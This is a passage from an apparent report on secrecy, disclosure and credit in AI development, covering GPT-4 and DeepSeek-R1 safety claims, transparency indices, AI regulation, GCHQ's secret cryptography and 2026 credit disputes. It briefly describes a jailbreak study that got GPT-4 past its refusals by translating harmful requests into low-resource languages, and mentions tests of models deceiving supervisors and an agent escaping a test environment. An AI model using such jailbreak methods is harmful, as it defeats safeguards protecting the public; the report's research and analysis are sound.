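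To know whether the test was fair, the researcher would also need the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse by having other copies of GPT-4 grade its answers against a written rubric, which distinguished refusals in the desired style from evasive refusals and forbidden content. If the test requests closely resembled the ones used in this training, the score would overstate how well GPT-4 handled unfamiliar requests. OpenAI checked its exam questions for such overlap, and it dropped a benchmark called BIG-bench after finding that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. It also admitted that it had not checked the data from the later stage of training for overlap with TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. It did not describe any check for the refusal test, and only OpenAI could have done one.

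OpenAI also credited the improvement to its own safety work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show what caused the drop. To find the cause, a researcher would need GPT-4 as it was before the safety training. More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI look for dangerous behaviour during development, but the public saw only a few answers from the early version, printed beside the final ones. Even comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is possible only until OpenAI retires them, as it eventually does with its old models.

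Another figure in the same paragraph is much easier to check. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.48% on RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, so outsiders could run the same prompts through both models. One good reason for companies to keep some test questions private is that published questions end up on the web and then in the training data of later models. But a company can publish a sample, the scoring rules and the number of questions without releasing the whole test.

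Outsiders with access only to the finished model did find weaknesses. In October 2023, three researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying each request in several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. This revealed a large gap in GPT-4's safeguards that a customer reading the 82% figure would not have suspected. The result does not refute that figure, which came from a different set of requests, and OpenAI had acknowledged that people could still get round the safeguards.

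OpenAI's best-known claim, that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, also needed correcting. Eric Martínez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that this ranking relied on figures from a February sitting, when many candidates have failed the exam the previous July. Compared with candidates in a July sitting, GPT-4 fell below the 69th percentile. Martínez could find the mistake because OpenAI had published the score and the data on human candidates came from other sources.

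### What the referees obtained from DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025, with a preprint describing how the company had trained it to solve mathematics and programming problems. The model's performance and low reported cost caused American technology shares to fall sharply. Eight months later, *Nature* published a version of the preprint with 83 pages of supplementary information and the referees' reports.

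The method rewards trial and error. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The program then compares each reward, r, with those of the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. If all 16 are wrong, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method therefore needs a model that can already guess fairly well.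 DeepSeek started from V3 Base, a model it had built earlier.

This makes it important to know where V3 Base got its ability. Press reports in January suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. In the supplementary information, DeepSeek (2025) added that some of the web pages used to train V3 Base contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", but said it had not included them on purpose.

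The referees could not verify this without the training data. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure. He relied on indirect evidence that other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's recipe and it seemed to work well enough without copied examples. That is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy, but weaker evidence that it didn't. Whether the method works without copying matters more to a scientist who wants to use it, but OpenAI forbids customers to use its output to build competing models, so it has more reason to care whether DeepSeek did copy.

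Referees also objected to language that made the model sound human, and DeepSeek toned it down. The referees asked for more detail about the data, and the company supplied counts. The trial-and-error stage used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 66,000 general requests, and a further stage used 804,745 worked examples. In the supplement, DeepSeek also disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for V3 Base.

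The largest addition concerned safety. According to *Nature*'s accompanying editorial, referees complained that DeepSeek had given too little information about safety tests, including how easily someone could turn R1 into a dangerous model. DeepSeek responded with a safety report covering standard tests, a test of its own, performance in many languages, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In the published paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also warned that jailbreaks could extract dangerous plans, and that R1's better reasoning made such plans more workable.

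DeepSeek rated its own service as safer than R1 alone, because the service has a separate filter that reviews risky conversations. People who download R1 don't get that protection unless they build a similar filter themselves. A reader who saw only the better rating would have overestimated the safety of the model that people had downloaded 10.9 million times.

| | GPT-4 report (2023) | DeepSeek-R1 paper and supplement (2025) |
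|---|---|---|
| Size | Withheld | 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token |
| Hardware and cost | Withheld | Mainly Nvidia H800 chips; about $294,000, plus about $6 million for the base model |
| Training method | Brief outline | Algorithm, settings and many of the prompts |
| Training data | Two broad sources | Types and amounts, without the data |
| Trained parameters | Withheld | Free to download |
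| Outside scrutiny | Over 50 experts chosen by OpenAI | Referees chosen by the journal |

Peer review did not get DeepSeek to disclose everything. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher who had published a critique of the paper complained that DeepSeek had not explained where its data came from, how it collected the data, or whether copyright was a problem. The researcher called the safety tests thorough but static, because they used fixed questions while real attackers change their approach.

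The missing training data also limits what anyone can conclude from R1's test scores. Kambhampati noted that a model trained on much of the web may have memorized the answers to well-known problems. DeepSeek described how it had tried to remove test questions from the training data, and reported results on recent mathematics competitions. The competition results are more useful to a sceptic. If a competition took place after a model's release, its questions cannot have been in the training data, and outsiders can test the model on them without trusting the company's account of that data.

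Even after peer review, Kambhampati doubts that the "thinking" text R1 writes before an answer reveals how it reached that answer, but he approved of the review process. He told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. This is organized skepticism working roughly as Merton described it. But the safety report appeared eight months after the public began using the model, too late to protect its first users.

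### Why open weights do not guarantee disclosure

An open-weight release makes a model's trained parameters public. With R1's parameters, a university can run the model on its own computers, repeat a safety test as often as it likes, look for patterns inside the network and retrain it. The developer cannot withdraw or quietly change the university's copy, as it could a model kept on its own servers. But the parameters are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which books the developer copied or which tests it ran but did not report.

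The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave DeepSeek two points on 12 questions about how it acquired training data. Both points were for explaining how it had used models to generate data. For one of them, the scorers cited details in the *Nature* paper, so peer review had made a small measurable difference. DeepSeek earned no points for disclosing its public datasets, its licensed sources, or the conditions of the people who prepared data. A user on the software site GitHub had asked for the name of the program DeepSeek used to collect web pages and received no reply.

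These questions come from an annual survey. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

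The average score for all companies was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. A good part of the last drop reflects changes in the survey rather than greater secrecy. Wan and colleagues scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged only about 22. Several companies scored in 2024 were no longer included, among them some with very high scores. The nine companies scored in both years fell from an average of about 55 to about 49, roughly a third of the overall drop.

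Even this smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers also rewrote many of the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquired data and monitored the use of their models. A company could therefore lose points without becoming more secretive. In 2024, moreover, every company submitted its own report for the survey, often including information it had never published. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic.

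The individual cases are better evidence. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. New questions can't easily explain drops that large, since Amazon lost only two points. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025.

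A company with a high score has answered the index's questions, but its answers may be wrong. The index is a better guide to whether outsiders could detect such errors. Wan and colleagues report that companies usually publish results from tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often explain the methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Two years after OpenAI published the 82% figure, readers still could not rule out that problem for any of the 13 companies.

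### When secrecy prevents misuse

OpenAI first withheld a model on safety grounds in February 2019. GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, and the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a paper on the method but released only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

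I think the staged release of GPT-2 was more defensible than its reputation suggests. Many researchers mocked the caution as a publicity stunt, and the feared wave of fake text did not arrive that year, but OpenAI did not know in February how people would use the model. It withheld what it considered dangerous, gave outside researchers access to study the risk, published what they found, and ended the secrecy within nine months. It also had little commercial reason to delay, since it was not selling GPT-2.

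OpenAI did almost the reverse with GPT-4, selling access to the model but withholding the description. A customer who wanted help making a poison needed GPT-4 to answer the question. Knowing how many parameters the model had would have been no use to that customer, but very useful to a competitor with thousands of chips.

The more serious safety argument for hiding training methods is that a company can put safeguards on its own model, but once it explains how to build one, other developers can train an equally capable model without them. Publication may also speed up a race in which companies cut back on testing, a danger OpenAI discussed when it released GPT-4. A published method cannot be recalled, and a dangerous one would spread as fast as R1's did. Praising R1, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on this kind of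 training might have been inspired by it in some way.

On this argument, competition and safety are both reasons for secrecy, so it is difficult to tell which one motivates a company. Whether the argument is right depends a lot on how long a technique can be kept secret. If several rivals will discover it within months, hiding it adds little safety and prevents others from checking it in the meantime. If publishing it would give thousands of people a dangerous ability that only a few laboratories have, even a year's delay could be valuable.

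The argument also justifies much less secrecy than companies tend to practice. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI showed how an early version had answered a request about making a dangerous chemical, and blacked out the chemistry. This was clearly right, because readers could see that the early model had complied and the later one refused without needing the recipe. But OpenAI could have published the number of requests in the refusal test, the rules for scoring them and the amount of overlap with the training data. Those details would not have helped anyone make a poison, and would have helped rivals very little.

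A company can also test its safety argument rather than just assert it. Before OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, since a malicious user might do the same. They concluded that it still fell short of the level OpenAI classed as high risk, and published a paper on the experiment. Anyone who thought the researchers had not tried hard enough could then say so, download the model and try harder. OpenAI still withheld the training data, and the experiment did not test whether releasing that data would be dangerous.

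When publishing evidence really would be dangerous, a developer can show it privately to someone independent. OpenAI proposed something similar in 2023, when it mentioned sharing details with third parties, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both let in outside evaluators.

### What developers must now publish

OpenAI was free to omit anything from the GPT-4 report. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer new general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the official template, companies name the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, list the largest sources, generally the top 10% of domain names by volume. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

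Developers must also document a model's architecture, size, training and use of computing power for regulators and, in part, for businesses that build on the model. The public has no right to see these documents. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, such as testing for large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice that most leading developers have signed, companies send full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce those risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

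California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of those risks and of outside evaluators' role in them. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A separate California law requires a general description of the data used to train generative AI.

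Neither the EU nor California would require OpenAI to publish most of what it withheld in 2023. The public would get a description of the training data, but the model's size, hardware, amount of computing and training method could remain secret. The rule on removed passages is the more important change for safety claims, because readers can ask about a gap if the developer has to mark it. The rule does not help with tests that the developer never mentioned.

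Developers now put most of their safety evidence in system cards. The one OpenAI attached to the GPT-4 report relied heavily on examples that expert testers had collected. A card for a leading model in 2026 is usually longer and contains many more measurements, including tests of whether the model could break into computer systems, deceive the people supervising it or help someone make a biological weapon. It often includes results from outside testers. Readers therefore know much more than they did in 2023 about what a developer looked for.

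They have not learned much more about how developers make the models, and the information is more scattered. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, OpenAI documented its later models in a mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. In April 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California's law now makes it harder for developers to skip the system card for a new frontier model, but lets them decide how much detail a summary needs.

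OpenAI could still publish its 82% claim today without the test questions. California's law would not require even a summary of the test, because most requests for disallowed content have nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The EU's AI Office could ask to see the questions, but a university researcher who doubted the figure would have to write a new test.

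## Secret cryptography and credit for work that cannot be published

When an employer keeps research secret, outsiders cannot check it and the researchers cannot get credit for it. In the early 1970s three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out a kind of encryption that now protects much of the internet. They could not tell anyone outside the intelligence community. American academics discovered the same methods a few years later, published them and became famous.

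### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared secret key. Armed forces had to deliver keys to every unit, which was expensive and risky. James Ellis of GCHQ wondered whether sharing a key was necessary. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, the idea of doing without one came to him in 1969 from a secret Bell Labs paper of the 1940s. Bell's engineers had proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that the caller needed no key.

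Ellis argued in 1970 that written messages could work in a similar way, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard.

A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11. The receiver publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and again keeps the remainder, which is 4. Working out that the right power is 7 requires the two primes. Anyone can find the primes of 33, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. (Cocks's own version was a special case of this method.)

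In 1974 Malcolm Williamson added a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send.

| | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| Method based on prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

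GCHQ disclosed the work only in December 1997, weeks after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that GCHQ began posting six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

The disclosure of GCHQ's earlier work hardly changed who got the credit. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for 2002, and Diffie and Hellman won it for 2015. The three GCHQ men received a milestone award from an engineering institute in 2010, according to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019). Even the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, which acknowledges GCHQ's earlier work, quotes a nomination crediting Diffie with creating "an entire new field of scientific inquiry".

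This is less unfair to Cocks than it may seem, because the academics did more than repeat his work. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys. They also did not think of digital signatures, which let anyone verify who sent a message. He thought people trying to secure a military did not notice problems that were obvious to anyone trying to secure ordinary business.

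GCHQ also had few people who could test the idea. In a 1976 note, Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that the method was secure. Nobody has ever proved it, and users trust such a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with RSA and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Nobody did until 1994, when about 600 volunteers pooled their computers to factor a 129-digit number. Their success showed everyone how much longer keys needed to be.

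### Why science rewards the first to publish

In Merton's account of priority, recognition depends on publication, which explains why Cocks got so little credit. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton also argued that several people usually make the same discovery independently, or would have made it before long. If so, an employer that keeps a finding secret often only delays when it becomes public, and somebody else gets the credit.

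The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David asked in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) why scientists would accept a rule under which the runner-up may get nothing for years of work. Part of their answer is that outsiders can't easily tell how hard or how well a scientist is working, so it makes sense to reward results. Only other experts can judge those results, and they must see them to do so. A second discovery of the same fact adds little to what society knows, so the first discoverer gets nearly all the reward. This gives scientists a strong reason to work fast and publish at once. It also makes the rewards of research uncertain, which is one reason universities pay a steady salary for teaching.

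Dasgupta and David recognized that the priority rule gives competing scientists good reason to hide partial results and useful techniques from one another until they are ready to publish. The rule also offers nothing to a scientist who is never allowed to publish, so an employer that keeps research secret has to reward its scientists in some other way.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

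Comparing salaries at open and secretive companies would be a poor way to measure how large that reward has to be. Suppose companies that allow publication pay a quarter less than secretive ones for the same biologist. An outstanding biologist could then earn $160,000 at a secretive company or $120,000 at an open one, while an average biologist could earn $100,000 or $75,000. If the outstanding biologist takes the open job and the average one takes the secretive job, a salary survey will show open companies paying 20% more.

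*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 2004) avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Stern surveyed postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had received several offers. In the working-paper version, companies that let employees publish offered 25% less on average. At that rate, a company that forbids publication would have to pay about a third more than one that allows it to make an equally attractive offer. The negative relationship remained when Stern excluded academic jobs, but it depended critically on comparing offers to the same person.

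Stern's estimate is for biologists of a generation ago, and it combines two opposing effects. Scientists may accept lower pay in order to publish, but companies may also pay more for scientists who keep up with academic research, because they benefit from employing them. The discount Stern observed is net of any such premium, so scientists may value publishing at more than 25% of their pay.

The estimate of a third is also an average. Later researchers asked people with science doctorates how much extra pay they would want in return for giving up publication in an otherwise identical job, and the answers varied widely. A company that bans publication may not need to pay everyone a third more, because it can hire the people who mind least. Those people may also care less about what scientists elsewhere think of their work, which would weaken one of the controls that Merton described.

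### Safety research that stays inside the company

Some safety staff at frontier developers are in much the same position as Cocks, because their employers have good reasons to keep their work secret. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain questions that would help an attacker. If the designer of a filter explains exactly what it blocks, people can work out what gets through. An analysis of how an AI agent escaped from a test environment may describe a security flaw that other companies have not fixed. But the same secrecy can hide results that are merely embarrassing.

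A former DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times in 2025 that being unable to publish was a career killer. The newspaper was reporting on the company's embargo on strategic papers. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. By his count, about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on long-term AI safety remained, though he couldn't speak for everyone who had left. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

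Unpublished work also makes researchers more dependent on their current employer. A university can read a candidate's papers, but it has to take an unpublished project on trust. A researcher with fewer job options risks more by telling a manager that a model isn't ready. The problem is probably smaller in AI than in most fields, because companies compete fiercely for experienced people and former colleagues can vouch for them. It is likely to be worse for junior staff, whom few people outside the company know.

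Company blogs are the closest thing to publication. A post can name its authors and appear within days, and outsiders can repeat the experiment if the post gives enough detail. But the company decides what to post and is most likely to reject unflattering findings. Researchers get no credit from the blog for findings the company rejects.

Credit in a system card or technical report is weaker. OpenAI listed contributors to the GPT-4 report by task, so readers can see who worked on safety testing, but not who discovered a particular flaw or who argued for including it. Responsibility for these documents can still give a critic some credibility. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, argued in The Atlantic after resigning in 2026 that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI says it continues to improve its safety measures.

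Managers can reward secret work through promotion and pay, since they can see it. They also have good reason to want to hear about dangerous flaws before customers find them. But a safety researcher's most valuable result is often one that delays a product, and the manager deciding on the promotion may be responsible for launching it on time, or own shares whose value depends on the launch. A researcher can avoid this conflict by running an undemanding test that finds nothing. Companies could counter this by paying a bounty for each serious flaw, or by having people with no stake in the product decide on promotions for safety staff.

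Academic science doesn't reward finding mistakes very well either. Journals prefer new results to corrections, and a scientist can waste months trying to repeat an experiment that never worked. But academic critics don't need permission from the people they criticize. Eric Martínez could publish his correction of GPT-4's bar exam ranking under his own name, while an OpenAI employee who noticed the same mistake would have needed the company's approval to publish it.

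Delayed release can combine secrecy with credit. When a software maker fixes a flaw that someone reported privately, the public notice names the finder. The arrangement works because finders usually set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they may publish even if the maker has not fixed the flaw. GCHQ set no deadline for releasing Ellis's work, and he died before it was made public.

A researcher can establish priority without revealing the finding. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. Researchers can now do the same with a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once the author releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the author posted it. A safety researcher could post the hash of a confidential report to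 prove that the report existed by that date. The hash wouldn't show whether the report was right, and nobody could look for mistakes until the report came out.

### A public proof and a secret weakness

In the first week of December 2026, Anthropic announced one mathematical result that anyone could check and another that almost nobody could.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that solved the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. When a globe spins, for example, its axis stays in place while the rest of the globe moves. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator of a standard kind, acting on a certain space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing one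 that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. Mathematicians who distrust Anthropic can run one themselves, after checking that the formal version states the right problem, or they can read the five pages. They don't need to know how Anthropic trained the model, and it doesn't matter that the people who confirmed the result work for a company with products to sell. The result therefore satisfies universalism and organized skepticism better than most claims by AI companies.

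Three days later, in a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not immediately threaten the public. They also said the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

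Outsiders therefore have to rely on governments, which at first sent mixed messages. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US notices issued on 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated to calm people down.

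Both notices could be accurate. A weakness might endanger military secrets that have to last for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk. But outsiders can't test this interpretation without knowing what the weakness is. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The centre is part of GCHQ, the agency that kept Cocks's discovery secret.

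The secrecy is easier to defend here than in almost any other case in this report. Publishing the method could let criminals and hostile governments read private data before anyone could replace the weak systems. The problem is very likely real, because two companies found weaknesses separately and two governments accept the discovery. The assurance that it poses no immediate threat is harder to judge, because only a few people have seen the evidence and both companies and governments have a reason to prevent panic. Outsiders can at least keep testing the newer standards, which are public. Several of these standards rely on lattice mathematics, on which Anthropic has recently published papers.

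GCHQ's experience suggests that the secret may not last. Academics reached Cocks's method four years after he did, without any hint that it existed, whereas every capable laboratory now knows there is something to find. The companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They gave no date for publishing the details, although secrecy will be much less useful once other organizations have moved their systems too.

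The companies did not name the researchers either. They also withheld the dates, so outsiders cannot tell which company was first. Each company could post a hash of its findings now to settle this later, but only if the hash function is not one of the algorithms they have broken.

### Disputes over credit in 2026

A proof checker can't show where a proof's ideas came from. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can, and released the proof and a version that a proof checker had verified.

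Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately, had spent most of a year on closely related problems. In mid-August they obtained a similar result for the forced Euler equations, which describe a fluid that has no viscosity and is pushed by an outside force. They had used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and had put their drafts into Codex throughout. They wanted to spend several weeks rewriting the proof so that people could read it.

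OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that it then set its newest model to work on all those still open. About 10,000 copies of the model, working as agents, solved Navier–Stokes some 88 hours after the effort began. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that this cost millions of dollars.

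Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from his work, since hardly anyone else he knew of was trying to use an outside force. He also suggested that the drafts in Codex might have helped. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked about training. He did not claim to know that OpenAI had used his data. Mills also reports Buckmaster's allegation that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, pushed to exclude Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

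OpenAI denied all the allegations, Scientific American reported. The company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differed significantly. It acknowledged their priority on the forced Euler problem and said it had offered them a joint announcement. But it said that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data derived from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

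Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. It said it had assigned every official version of the problem to different groups of agents. Two of those versions involve an outside force, so it didn't need a tip to try an approach with one. Its agents also solved the Euler problem without an outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which makes similar approaches less suspicious. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence proving that the pair's private work had trained the model.

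The rumour still helped OpenAI, which says it prompted the effort. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw may be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. Dasgupta and David expected competing scientists to hide partial results, but scientists may now have to hide that they have a result at all. They may also have to publish before they are ready. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster apologized for how badly written they were. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, then signed an open letter criticizing AI laboratories for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding.

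Anthropic faced a similar complaint two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that its agents had found an unusual system in viral DNA with only high-level direction from its scientists. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, starting from more than 200,000 enzymes that write DNA and finishing with 20 candidates for people to read about. One of these, whose function is still unknown, had a long array of repeats resembling part of CRISPR, the gene-editing system.

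Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", according to Recul. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. He finds it more plausible that earlier knowledge and human direction played a larger part than Anthropic suggested.

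Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", the company's name for the discovery. Anthropic also said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The point about published work is strong under the ordinary rule of priority. Mestre cannot claim priority from private drafts, just as Cocks could not claim it from classified work at GCHQ. But priority doesn't settle whether the drafts contributed to the result. If they did, Anthropic would owe Mestre an acknowledgement even though it published first.

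Neither Mestre nor Buckmaster can test the companies' denials, because the companies hold the training data and access records. An independent auditor with access to both could search them for the drafts. A draft in the training data would be strong evidence that the model had learned from it. Failing to find one would be less conclusive in OpenAI's case, because the company's caveat covers data derived from the pair's work, which might no longer resemble the original text.

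Some journals are already trying to keep unpublished work away from AI companies. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both disputes in explaining why referees for two medical journals may not use AI tools to assess a manuscript. A referee who uploads a paper shares it with the tool's owner, and the editors cannot verify which tool the referee used or how well it protects the paper.

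## OpenAI's equity agreements and the financial interests of researchers

Researchers at frontier developers receive much of their pay as shares. A safety researcher who owns these shares has a personal reason to hope that a test finds nothing dangerous. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had also claimed the power to take back equity from former employees who criticized it.

### What departing staff had to sign

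Equity is a claim on part of a company's value. Employees usually earn it gradually, which is called vesting. On a common schedule, a quarter of a grant vests after one year and the rest in instalments over the next three, so someone who leaves after two years keeps half. Staff at young technology companies often expect to earn more from equity than from salary, and they think of vested equity as pay they already own. At that time, OpenAI issued units that entitled their holders to a share of future profits, rather than ordinary shares.

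On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who left OpenAI could lose their vested units. In a summary that Willison (2024) reproduces, Piper wrote that the exit agreement forbade former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested units, which were likely worth millions of dollars.

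The documents governing the equity required departing employees to sign a general release, which usually means giving up the right to sue. OpenAI's version also contained the ban on criticism, so people who had accepted the equity years earlier learned of it only when they were leaving. In two cases that Vox reviewed, they had seven days to sign. The documents also let OpenAI exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which employees of a private company can turn equity into cash. Equity that can't be sold is worth little for the time being, so OpenAI could have punished critics without cancelling their equity.

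Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who described a chilling effect on publication at OpenAI, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

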